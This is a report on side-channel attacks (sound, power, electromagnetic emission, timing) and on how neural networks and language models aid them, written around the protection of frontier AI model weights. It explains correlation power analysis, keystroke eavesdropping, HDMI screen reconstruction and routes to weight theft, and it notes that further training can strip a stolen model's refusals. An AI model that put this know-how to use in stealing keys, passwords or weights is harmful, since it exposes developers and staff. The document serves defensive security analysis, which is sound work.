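# Deep-learning side-channel attacks and the protection of frontier model weights

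## Side channels, model weights and where the weights are kept

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that can reveal a secret to an observer. In a side-channel attack, the attacker records such an effect (the machine's sound, radio emission, power draw or computing time) and uses the recording to infer the information the machine was handling. In a deep-learning side-channel attack, a neural network makes that inference. These attacks matter to AI companies mainly because the companies need to keep the weights of frontier models secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up these models, the most capable AI systems, and anyone who holds them can run the models.

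Typing is an everyday example of a side channel. An employee enters a password on a work computer while a personal phone lies on the desk. Each key sounds slightly different, so malware on the phone can use the microphone to work out the password. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security for the US research organization RAND (2024), described this case in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The work computer has no fault, and its password check and encryption both work. The password still leaks because a physical mechanism always has to carry out computation, which people think of as abstract.

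Most of the published work covers four channels: sound, electromagnetic emission, power draw and timing. Sound leaks information because moving parts such as keys and relays make noises that vary with what they are doing. Electromagnetic emission leaks it because switching currents radiate in a pattern that follows the switching. Power draw leaks it because a circuit's consumption varies with the activity of its individual transistors, and therefore with both the operation and the data, as *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains. Timing leaks it because programs skip unneeded steps, branch on conditions and find some data in fast memory and some in slow, so different inputs take different amounts of time. Measuring sound, emissions or power usually requires a sensor near the machine, although software on shared hardware can sometimes read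 power use. An attacker can often measure timing from across a network.

### From teletypewriters to smart cards

Governments knew about the problem decades before academics published on it. *TEMPEST*, a 1972 internal article from the US National Security Agency, declassified in 2007, traces the discovery to a Bell laboratory during the Second World War. A researcher was testing a device that enciphered teletypewriter messages for the Army and Navy, and noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He could read the plain text of the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this in the field, so Bell's engineers moved into a building across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center in New York, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later had produced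 about 75 percent of the text.

Bell suggested shielding the machines, filtering their power and signal lines, and masking the signal with other signals. The Signal Corps rejected the shielded version because Bell had nearly encased the machine, which made it hard to cool and maintain. Instead, it told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. People forgot the problem after the war until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it in the same device and reported reading plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The next policy asked stations to control 200 feet in every direction or to run at least ten teletypewriters at once, so that the signals would mask one another. NSA admits that the 200 feet was arbitrary and was the largest zone most stations could maintain. Sound was easier to stop. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone outside the room usually spoiled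 the recording, and the greater danger was a microphone inside the room.

The agency gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which is still the government's name for the study and control of compromising emissions from electronic equipment.

The open literature starts with Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which showed that an observer could recover an entire secret key from how long a computer took to use it. Systems such as RSA, a widely used method of encryption, raise a number to a secret power. A simple program works through that power bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The multiplication time depends on the numbers involved, so someone who knows the messages can test a guess at each bit by checking whether it accounts for part of the variation in the total times. With 250 timings,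 this test favored the right guess over the wrong one in 88.5 percent of Kocher's trials. Later bits are easier to guess, and a wrong guess soon becomes apparent because the guesses after it don't fit the timings.

Kocher also worked out that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as the square of the noise, a rule that holds well beyond timing attacks. If random delays were a hundred times larger than the natural variation, an attack that needs 1,000 timings would need about 10 million. That is a real obstacle, but Kocher did not consider it an adequate margin for cryptography. He preferred to scramble each message with a random number first, so that the attacker no longer knows what the machine is computing on.

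*Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000), which first appeared at a conference in 1998, built on Kocher's work and introduced both the concept and the general name of side-channel cryptanalysis, which is codebreaking that uses data from a cipher's implementation.

Power measurements followed in 1999, when Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, recorded the current that smart cards drew while encrypting. They called each set of measurements a trace, a word researchers now use for a recording of any side-channel signal during one run of a computation. A trace from a typical card visibly showed all 16 rounds of the cipher it was running. Where the key's effect was too faint to see, they compared averages over many traces, in which everything unrelated to a correct guess about the key gradually cancels out. They extracted keys from almost 50 different products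 in their own laboratory. They warned that shielding and added noise increase the number of traces an attack needs, possibly beyond what anyone could collect, but never eliminate the signal.

### Covert channels, copying by query, and ordinary intrusion

Three other ways of getting information out of a computer often share headlines with side channels, and evidence about them does not carry over.

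A covert channel is a hidden path over which a compromised device deliberately sends data out. RAND cites malware that makes a computer's internal speakers transmit by ultrasound, and a technique that turns an internal data cable into a radio transmitter. From outside, the sound or radio wave may look much like a side-channel signal. The difference is that somebody has already put malicious software on the machine that holds the secret, and this software can pick the data and encode it for easy reception. A side-channel attacker has to make do with whatever leaks. Data rates from covert-channel experiments are therefore a poor guide to what an uncompromised machine gives away. (In the typing example there is malware as well, but it sits on the phone. The work computer sends nothing on purpose, so the attack still counts as a side channel.)

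An attacker can also copy a model by asking it questions. Every answer depends on the weights and so carries a little information about them. In query-based extraction, the attacker collects enough answers to calculate some of the weights. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models. Experts disagree about whether anyone could extend this to a whole model; those RAND interviewed described such an attack as anything from very easy to obviously infeasible. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the answers, which gives it similar behavior but not the original weights. Both methods use the content of the answers, whereas an attacker who measures how long the replies take is using a side channel.

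Attackers can also steal weights through ordinary intrusion, using unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees or tampered equipment. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking model weights, and side channels are one of them. Many of the others are cheap. For example, anyone can spend $180 on a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of the computer it plugs into. A spy with access to such methods has little reason to use side channels unless the easier methods are blocked, or leaving no trace on the target matters more than speed. Attackers can also combine side channels with other methods. A password recovered from the sound of typing is useful only to someone who then logs in with it. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps a thief get closer to the weights, even when other steps must follow.

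### What the weights are worth and where they sit

To train a model, a developer runs a program that processes an enormous body of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. RAND quotes estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief who gets the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

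The thief also escapes supervision, because a company can watch how customers use its model and cut them off, but it can't watch a copy on someone else's hardware. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that further training can also strip out the refusals that the developer trained in. To run the weights, a thief needs computing power, some expertise and the architecture, which is the plan of the model's layers and dimensions. RAND treats the architecture as a minor hurdle, since it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

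A stolen model that can help someone do terrible harm can still do so after a better one comes out. Nevo therefore argues that the risk of misuse remains even if a stolen model becomes outdated within months. Nevo accepts that a model's age matters more in economic competition between countries, though even there a theft might save the thief years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws a related contrast with the theft of research methods. A stolen training recipe may in the long run be worth more than any single model, but only to an organization with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file works immediately. By RAND's count, a model that ranked among the best of its day has leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice.

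Model weights are stored as files, which reach terabytes in size for the largest models. A company can encrypt them in storage and while they move between storage and the servers that use them. In both cases, the encryption protects the weights only if the key stays secret.

Weights are harder to protect in use than in storage. An accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does the arithmetic of training and running models, multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the user's prompt, and it ordinarily needs the weights unencrypted to do this. Software flaws can expose data in a GPU's memory without any side channel. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, let one program read what another had left in that memory, possibly including weights. Confidential computing, a form of hardware protection that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's owner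 and its other software during processing, is meant to prevent this kind of access. Physical leakage is a separate problem. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, note that manufacturers have designed AI hardware mainly for performance, with little attention to such leakage.

Copies of the weights also accumulate in places nobody planned for. Research teams keep local copies, training runs leave checkpoints behind, and researchers forget temporary copies they have made. Security at a datacenter does not protect a copy on a laptop. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, a company's internal use, public access over the internet, and use by other organizations on their own premises.

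The risk of a side-channel leak depends as much on the state of the weights as on where they are kept. An encrypted file on an idle disk leaks nothing this way because no computation is taking place. The weights can leak when a machine encrypts, decrypts, moves or runs them.

### Four kinds of secret

The published attacks differ in what they recover. Some recover what staff type and see, including passwords and research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code on a screen can be enough to give away a valuable method.

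Other attacks recover cryptographic keys, which are attractive targets because they are so small. A key is commonly 256 bits long, while one terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times as much, and the key may decrypt all of it. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights directly through a side channel, but for this reason it still takes side channels seriously as a way to steal a key or a login. Side channels were among the topics on which the experts RAND consulted disagreed most.

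Other attacks target users' prompts and the model's answers. These attacks can expose customers' information without revealing the weights, but the leak comes from inference servers, which run the trained model to answer requests and therefore also hold its weights.

The remaining attacks target the model itself. Architecture recovery reveals the layers and dimensions but not the weights, while weight extraction recovers the weights, exactly or approximately. Mohammadi and colleagues stress how much this differs from attacking a key. A model may have billions of parameters, which leak to different degrees in different layers, and the irregular scheduling of work on AI hardware adds noise. An attacker's access also depends on where the model runs. Anyone who buys a smart camera or a drone can open it and put a probe on the chip, while in a cloud datacenter the likelier observer is another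 customer whose software shares the hardware.

### Attacker classes and security levels

How much these attacks matter depends on the attacker. RAND sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. OC1 is roughly one person with some training, a few days and $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with months and $1 million, or an insider with far less money and far better access. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with roughly 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to these classes. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations, but RAND claims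 only that an SL5 system could plausibly thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

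## What neural networks add to side-channel attacks

Neural networks help side-channel attackers mainly with interpreting recordings. They can often extract more information from a recording than older statistical methods can, but they can't recover information that never reached the sensor. Researchers have measured the improvement over older methods best in attacks on cryptographic keys, because anyone can test a new method on the same public recordings.

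### Testing a guess by correlation

The standard classical method, correlation power analysis, tests guesses at a secret by checking how well they predict the measured power or emission. To make these predictions, the attacker needs a leakage model, a rule for how the signal depends on the data. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (Panoff, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes one common model, in which a chip draws more power when the number it is handling contains more 1s in binary.

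In an invented example of the test, a chip multiplies every input by a secret number, which the attacker knows is 3, 5 or 7. The attacker sends in four known inputs and measures the chip's power use each time. Then, for each possible secret, the attacker calculates the four products and counts the 1s in each one's binary form. If the secret is 3, the input 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s.

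| Known input | Measured power | 1s expected if the secret is 3 | 1s expected if it is 5 | 1s expected if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 13.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 11.9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with measured power | | 0.98 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall together perfectly. The expected counts for 3 have a correlation close to 1 with the measurements, while those for 5 and 7 correlate negatively, so the attacker picks 3. With only four measurements, a wrong guess could easily fit by chance. Real signals are also much noisier, and an attack may need anything from a handful of traces to hundreds of thousands. The attacker usually doesn't know when the multiplication happens, so they repeat the test at every point in the trace.

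A long key doesn't prevent a side-channel attack, because the attacker can work on it in pieces. AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, often has a 16-byte key, and each byte has 256 possible values. Testing the bytes one at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying whole keys would take up to 2^128.

### Replacing the leakage model

Correlation power analysis is an unprofiled attack, meaning the attacker works directly on the target. In a profiled attack, the attacker first uses labelled recordings, often of a similar device, to learn how the device leaks information, and then applies this to the target. The classical version, the template attack, dates from 2002. The attacker runs a practice device with known keys and calculates the average trace for each value the chip might handle and how much traces vary around it, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. These statistics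 form a template for each value, and the attacker checks which template best fits a trace from the target.

A neural network can take the place of the templates. The attacker trains it on traces from the practice device, each labelled with the value the chip was handling, and the network finds its own rule connecting the two. Given a new trace, it outputs a probability for each possible value. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, set out how an attacker combines these outputs. Each guess at the key implies a particular value for each trace, and the guess's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave those values:

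score(guess) = Σ log p(value implied by the guess | trace)

The attacker picks the guess with the highest score. A network can succeed this way even if it is nearly useless on any one trace. Blind guessing among 256 values gives each a probability of about 0.4 percent. If a network gave the right value a probability of 0.5 percent on every trace and a wrong value 0.4 percent, the right value would be about five billion times as likely as the wrong one after 100 traces.

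Networks also work without a practice device, though less naturally, because they need labels. Panoff and colleagues describe a method by Timon that trains a separate network for each possible value of a piece of the key, using the labels that would be correct if that value were right. Only the right value produces labels related to the traces, so its network should learn best. The method requires many rounds of training, and a network may simply memorize its data.

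Neural networks appeal to attackers mainly because they need less manual preparation. In one AES program that Panoff and colleagues mention, only 0.00028 percent of the encryption time concerns the value an attacker usually wants. Attackers using classical methods have to find such moments and line up their traces so that the same moment falls at the same point in each. Some chips insert random delays to prevent this alignment. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, slides small pattern detectors along the trace, so it can recognize a pattern wherever it occurs. Networks can also learn to defeat masking, a defense in which the chip combines the secret with random numbers so that no single moment in the trace reveals it. Defeating simple masking requires combining information from two moments, and a network can learn from examples which two to combine.

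### Gains on public benchmarks

Most comparisons use ASCAD, a public database that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI released in 2018. Its original set holds 60,000 recordings, called traces, of a small chip running AES with masking. *Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks* (Zaid, Bossuet and colleagues, 2020) presents convolutional networks for ASCAD and other public datasets and reports how many traces from the target the networks needed to recover one byte of the key.

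| Recordings | Template attack | Earlier network | Network of Zaid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD, aligned | 450 | 1,146 | 191 |
| ASCAD, random shifts of up to 50 points | 4,900 | more than 5,000 | 244 |
| ASCAD, random shifts of up to 100 points | more than 5,000 | more than 5,000 | 270 |
| AES_HD, no masking, weak signal | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1,050 |
| AES_RD, random delays | more than 500 | 10 | 5 |

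The networks' clearest advantage is on misaligned traces. When the ASCAD traces were shifted by up to 50 points, the template attack needed about eleven times as many traces, while the new network needed only 28 percent more. The gain on aligned traces is less certain, because the template attack worked on a compressed version of each trace, and Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that the compression may have discarded useful information. The earlier network did worse than the template attack on aligned traces, so using a neural network doesn't guarantee a gain. The new network has about 17,000 parameters, compared with 66 million in the earlier one, so these attacks don't need large models.

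Perin, Wu and Picek (2022), in *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, removed more of the manual work. Earlier studies had mostly used a 700-point window that the makers of ASCAD had chosen using knowledge of the random masks. Perin and colleagues used the full traces of 100,000 points, averaged down to a shorter length, and gave the network no information about the masks. Their best networks recovered a key byte from a single trace. To find them, they trained 500 candidates, which took 33 hours on one graphics card for the best type of network. However, when they retrained their best designs for all 16 bytes of the key, one design recovered every byte within 20 traces, but another failed on ten of the 16 even with 3,000. On a different dataset, their best network needed one trace when they chose the window for it and 400 when they did not.

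A year earlier, Bronchain, Cassiers and Standaert (2021), in *Give Me 5 Minutes*, had recovered the full ASCAD key from a single encryption using "well-known techniques" and no neural network. Learning the leakage and carrying out the attack took less than five minutes in total. Perin and colleagues note that the attack used the random masks to find the informative points. This was an advantage, since an outside attacker may not know the masks. Even so, results on ASCAD can't support the claim that only deep learning breaks masked chips. Methods with and without neural networks have both improved, and Wu, Perin and Picek observe that researchers considered these datasets difficult only a few years before a single measurement was enough to break them.

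The evidence that networks tolerate noise is more mixed. On AES_HD, where the signal is weak, the network cut the number of traces needed from 25,000 to 1,050. But when Perin and colleagues added artificial noise to a second ASCAD set, the networks' lead over templates shrank. At the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the informative part of a recording relative to the rest), all methods performed about equally.

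Bursztein and colleagues found that neural networks and correlation tests can work better together. They attacked a chip with dedicated AES circuits, which leak much less than AES software does. Correlation alone made little progress, and the network's predictions were barely better than chance, but the researchers recovered keys when they fed the network's output into an ordinary correlation test.

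### From the practice device to the target

The trace counts above leave out the practice traces. Zaid and colleagues used 50,000 labelled ASCAD traces to train and tune a network that then needed 191 from the target. Panoff and colleagues propose a measure that counts both, weighting each target trace at least ten times as heavily as a practice trace because the attacker might get caught while collecting it. Even with that weighting, practice traces account for about 94 percent of the 191-trace attack's total. Panoff and colleagues chose the weights only for illustration, but when they ranked published attacks this way, an attack that needed far fewer real practice traces came first, ahead of the one that needed the fewest target traces.

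A profiled attack also normally assumes that the attacker can train the network on a copy of the target that runs the same code and is under the attacker's full control. The original ASCAD recordings make the attack easier still because they all come from one chip. The network is therefore trained on the same device it later attacks, which is rarely possible in a real theft.

Two chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform, and a network trained on one chip can learn that chip's quirks as if they were part of the leak. Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported in *Mind the Portability* (2020) that ignoring such differences can easily make an attack look ten times as efficient as it is. Panoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network trained on one device failed on a second. A similar network trained on four devices was 99.9 percent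 accurate on a device not used in training.

Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026), in *s-MDM*, measured the same effect on four nominally identical boards running unprotected AES. After training on one board, the network never settled on the right value for another board and still ranked about 18 wrong values above it. With two training boards it needed 586 traces to find the right value, and with three it needed 109. They then tested a board with a different layout, which should have been an easier target because its signal-to-noise ratio was about twelve times higher. The network trained on three boards did worse than blind guessing on it in all three trials. Adding artificial traces that imitated a wider range of devices largely solved this problem, but on the nominally identical board that method did worse than training on more real boards.

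Networks also perform worse on recordings from a new laboratory or room. Bursztein and colleagues trained a network on recordings from Munich and tested it on recordings of another chip in Zurich, then did the reverse, and the teams never visited each other's laboratories. The network still detected the leak, but much less strongly than on the chip it was trained on. For the chip with dedicated AES circuits, they moved only to another room, with a second chip and mostly different equipment. In that test, 128,000 traces were not enough to recover the full key. After they collected many more, the attack succeeded at some probe positions, but only with more than 650,000 traces.

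Networks don't always perform worse on a device they weren't trained on. Bursztein and colleagues cite a 2019 attack on a security-certified chip running RSA, in which the researchers reported that training carried over well from one device to another. An attacker who can collect some labelled traces from the target can also adjust a trained network instead of starting again. Panoff and colleagues report one case in which about 800 extra traces were enough. Labelling the traces requires knowing what the target was computing when they were recorded, which would be difficult for someone outside the building.

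*Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a study of eavesdropping through phones, describes the same dependence on particular hardware outside cryptography, in attacks that use cameras, radio and motion sensors. Each recording mixes the signal with the physical response of the tested device, so a network trained on a handful of phones may not work on a new one.

AI servers also differ in their software. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that input size, number format and compiler optimizations all change the traces a model produces. A spy can buy a popular GPU to practice on, but matching the developer's private software is harder. Unprofiled attacks such as correlation power analysis avoid the transfer problem because they don't use data from a second device.

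### Whether deep learning is what endangers models

Panoff and colleagues write that machine learning, especially deep learning, has greatly increased the threat from side channels. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) says that neural networks extract keys more efficiently than classical statistics. Benchmarks partly support this for keys, particularly when recordings are misaligned, but the claim doesn't carry over to the theft of weights.

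The strongest published attacks on weights use classical correlation. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* and found that most of it adapts correlation power analysis from cryptography, including BarraCUDA, which recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an NVIDIA GPU. This approach works because, as in the toy example, a chip running a model multiplies inputs by weights. An attacker who knows the inputs can therefore calculate what each guess at a weight would produce, without labelled recordings. However, Qaiss and colleagues note that these attacks recover only a small number of weights, either from the early layers of small models or by assuming that the attacker already knows the preceding weights.

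Learned classifiers outperform other methods when the attacker has to choose among a limited set of categories and has no formula for the signal. Networks do well at recognizing keystrokes, for example, because nobody can calculate how the G key sounds on a particular laptop, but anyone can record it many times. They are also good at guessing the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from its traffic, as in the Whisper Leak attack. Recovering a model's architecture suits them too, since models use only a few types of layer and an attacker can run known models to produce labelled examples.

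Deep learning adds to the danger mostly indirectly. It helps attackers steal a password or key that might unlock the weights, or learn a model's design, but it has so far done little to help them read the weights themselves from a chip's emissions. The main published method of weight extraction does not rely on neural networks, so defenses designed only against neural networks would miss it.

### Language models as assistants

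The networks discussed so far are small and do one job. Large language models might instead do some of the human researcher's work. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on iPhones with a system called SCAgent. The attacker in the study has an ordinary app on the phone, with no special permissions, and tries to infer what the owner is doing in other apps from information that the operating system gives to every app. A language model suggested which system functions might leak information, and automatic checks discarded suggestions that were invented, impossible or uninformative.

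SCAgent found 39 ways of measuring such leaks that nobody had reported before. Using these and known ones, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 percent accuracy, and which of 100 websites the owner was visiting with 96.7 percent. That was only 4 and 3 percentage points better than the best earlier attacks. Blocking the known leaks would have achieved little, because accuracy was still 95.0 percent for apps and 90.1 percent for websites when Xu and colleagues excluded every channel known from earlier iPhone studies. On iOS 26.4.2, a much newer version, SCAgent reached 96.5 percent for websites and 82.0 percent for apps, though the test on apps used far less data. Xu and colleagues reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026.

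These results matter more for staff phones than for datacenters. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out power, electromagnetic and other physical channels, and write that extending SCAgent to these channels would require new ways of measuring and checking. Their experiments show that language models can speed up the search for leaks in software, where a program can test each idea automatically. A physical attack also needs someone to get a sensor close enough to the machine.

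Side-channel attackers can skip the separate task of breaking a cipher's mathematics. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* cites a benchmark in which 18 language models tried 2,358 decryption problems, and reports that none broke any properly implemented modern cipher. Newer models have since overtaken those 18, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

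## Keyboards, screens and other staff devices

Anyone who can get a microphone or an antenna close enough to an employee's keyboard and monitor can pick up information from them. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) trained a neural network to recognize a laptop's keys by their sound. Most researchers now compare their keyboard results with those in that paper, *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*. The network identified 95 percent of key presses from a nearby phone's recording and 93 percent from a recording made in Zoom. These figures, widely reported in the press, come from a single laptop in favorable conditions.

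### One laptop and 900 key presses

The laptop was a 2021 MacBook Pro, and the phone lay 17 centimeters from it. For each recording method, someone pressed each of the 36 letter and digit keys 25 times, with varying pressure and different fingers, for a total of 900 presses. Harrison and colleagues do not state how many people typed. They trained the network on some of the presses and tested it on 180 others from the same recordings. Nobody typed words, and the keys did not include the space bar, shift or backspace. Harrison and colleagues argue that an attack on one MacBook could work on many, because Apple uses the same keyboard across several models, but they did not test a second keyboard or a second room.

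The phone test was also small. The network made nine errors in 180 presses, so if the presses count as independent, its true accuracy on that laptop could be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent. Each key was also recorded separately, so changes in background sound between recordings could have helped the network tell the keys apart. That probably isn't the main explanation for its accuracy, since in five of the nine errors it chose a key right next to the correct one. Neighboring keys sound alike because their vibrations take similar paths through the case.

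The Zoom test did not fully reproduce an attack over a real call. The victim was the only participant, and Zoom saved the sound on the victim's own laptop with noise suppression at its lowest setting, so the sound went through Zoom's software but not across the internet to a listener. The results also depended on how Harrison and colleagues divided the data. Accuracy on the key presses they used for tuning reached 96 percent with a random division, but never rose above 52 percent when every key was equally represented in each part.

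Unstable training seems to have caused that drop, because Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025) later averaged 96.7 percent over five runs with an equal division. Their paper, *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, used the same type of network and the same Zoom recordings. Some of the other networks they tried gave wildly different results from one run to the next.

### From keys to passwords

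A password is only useful if every character is right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a 12-character password without a mistake is the accuracy per key raised to the 12th power. This is about 54 percent at 95 percent accuracy per key, and about 42 percent at 93 percent.

This chance assumes the attacker hears the password only once. Staff type the same password many times, and wrong guesses tend to be keys next to the right one, so an attacker who can listen again or try several guesses would do better. Capital letters and symbols make the task harder. Harrison and colleagues found earlier studies that could recognize a press of the shift key, but none that could pick out its release among the sounds of other keys. Without the release, an attacker can't tell which of the letters after the press are capitals.

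### Unfamiliar keyboards, rooms and microphones

An eavesdropper in a café usually can't train a network on the victim's keyboard. In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards, using an external microphone, the laptop's own microphone and call software. Four ordinary networks recognized between 88.5 and 95.3 percent of key presses on keyboards they had trained on, but only 47.9 to 58.1 percent on other keyboards. As with the chips in the previous section, the networks had partly learned the quirks of the devices used in training.

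Maurya and colleagues then built a network, also called DECKER, whose training penalizes it for keeping information that identifies the keyboard. It reached 98.9 percent on familiar keyboards and 81.3 percent on unfamiliar ones. They describe this as the first strong result across keyboards. However, Harrison and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Bai, Liu and Song that used an older kind of classifier and reached 72 percent against unknown typists and keyboards. That attack covered only two laptops.

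Maurya, DECKER's first author, reported further tests in a master's thesis, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026). The table compares the results with the earlier ones. Its last column repeats the password calculation for each accuracy, again assuming independent errors.

| Test | Keys correct | Chance of a flawless 12-character password |
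|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues: same laptop, phone beside it | 95% | 54% |
| Harrison and colleagues: same laptop, Zoom recording | 93% | 42% |
| Maurya and colleagues: ordinary networks, new keyboards | 48–58% | 0.01–0.15% |
| Maurya and colleagues: DECKER, new keyboards | 81.3% | 8% |
| Maurya: DECKER, new typists | 82.7% | 10% |
| Maurya: DECKER, trained in quieter rooms, tested in cafés and outdoors | 78.9% | 6% |
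| Maurya: DECKER, trained on laptop audio, tested on phone or call audio | 74.6% | 3% |
| Maurya: speech network, call audio, new keyboards and typists | 50.9% | 0.03% |

The last two rows both involve calls, but the 74.6 percent comes from a test meant to isolate the change of microphone or channel. The 50.9 percent test also involved new keyboards and typists, and Maurya used a general speech network for it instead of DECKER. A stranger listening in on a video call would face conditions closer to the 50.9 percent test.

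In the DECKER tests, the network also received the exact time of every key press from a log on the typist's computer, which a real eavesdropper would lack. When Maurya and colleagues shifted these times at random by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards fell from 81.3 to 69.6 percent. Harrison and colleagues found the presses automatically, but for the Zoom recordings their method relied on knowing how many presses to expect.

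Maurya's thesis includes a test of continuous typing over calls, in which the network had to detect the key presses itself. With unfamiliar keyboards and call channels, the best system got 27.5 percent of characters wrong and the others 44 to 54 percent. These figures need confirmation because the thesis is inconsistent about another result, giving 16.4 percent in one place as the best system's error rate in familiar conditions and in another as its error rate for new typists and keyboards.

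Results also vary in other studies with background noise. Park, Ayati and Cai (2025), in *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models*, cite work by Giallanza and colleagues that recognized 41.8 percent of keystrokes and 27 percent of words in noisy surroundings. The experiment in *Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (2024) used typing patterns and kept the background noise in its recordings of 20 typists. Success depended on how much each person's typing varied.

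Among these results, the best accuracy for a keyboard the attacker has never recorded before is about 80 percent per key, given a usable recording of the typing and the time of each press. That figure comes from one research group working with its own data. Maurya and colleagues imagine an eavesdropper one to three meters away but do not report accuracy by distance.

### Correction by language models

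Language models can repair many of the errors if the victim is typing ordinary sentences. In an example from Ayati and colleagues, the network outputs "attwnded" and the language model changes it to "attended". They also assembled 1,000 English sentences from Harrison and colleagues' recordings of single key presses and added artificial noise. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the two sets of recordings, with medium noise, GPT-4o raised the score from 0.08 to 0.92. A model about one sixty-seventh the size, fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.91. With heavy noise, GPT-4o raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64.

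Ayati and colleagues chose their noise levels to produce accuracies of roughly 95, 85 and 70 percent per character. Their results therefore show how well a language model repairs text with a given share of errors, but not how many errors the noise in a real office would cause. The recordings also didn't include the space bar, so the researchers assumed that the network would recognize spaces as well as it recognized letters. Knowing where words begin and end makes correction much easier.

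Maurya and colleagues tested language-model correction on DECKER's output for unfamiliar keyboards. GPT-4 raised the share of correct characters from 81.3 to 93.2 percent and the share of perfect sentences from 42.6 to 72.8 percent. The right key was among DECKER's five best guesses 95.7 percent of the time, which leaves a lot of room for correction. But all participants typed the same paragraph, which begins with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Language models have seen that sentence many times in training, so correction could help less with a private email.

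Before correction, 42.6 percent of the sentences were flawless, which is surprisingly high for an accuracy of 81.3 percent. Maurya and colleagues describe a sentence in their speed tests as 40 to 60 characters. If errors were independent, that accuracy would produce a flawless 40-character sentence only about once in 4,000 attempts. Either the errors were concentrated in certain sentences, or the sentence test was easier than the test on single keys. If errors do cluster, an attacker would recover more complete passwords than the table suggests, because some recordings would be almost free of errors.

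Language models help much less with passwords than with sentences. They increased the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points when the passwords were the kind people invent, with familiar words and common substitutions, but by at most 2 to 3 points when they were random strings. To recover a random password, an attacker has to rely almost entirely on the sound of the keys.

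### Reading a screen from its cable

A screen shows things the victim never types, such as experimental results, colleagues' documents and messages from other people. If the screen is an external monitor, its video cable emits some of the picture as radio waves. Wim van Eck gave the first public demonstrations of reading a monitor this way in the 1980s. Modern digital cables such as HDMI are harder to read than older analog ones, because their encoding makes the relationship between a pixel's brightness and the signal less direct. Eavesdropping software designed for analog video produces blurred, barely legible pictures from their emissions.

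Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, trained a convolutional network to reconstruct the picture on a screen from the radio signal of an HDMI cable. They concentrated on text and measured the character error rate, roughly the share of characters that come out wrong. Their system's average rate was more than 60 percentage points lower than that of earlier freely available software, so the older software must have misread most characters. The new system's error rate could still be as high as almost 40 percent, assuming the old rate was no higher than 100 percent. Near that limit, a reader could probably tell what a document was about but could not rely on a password or a line of code.

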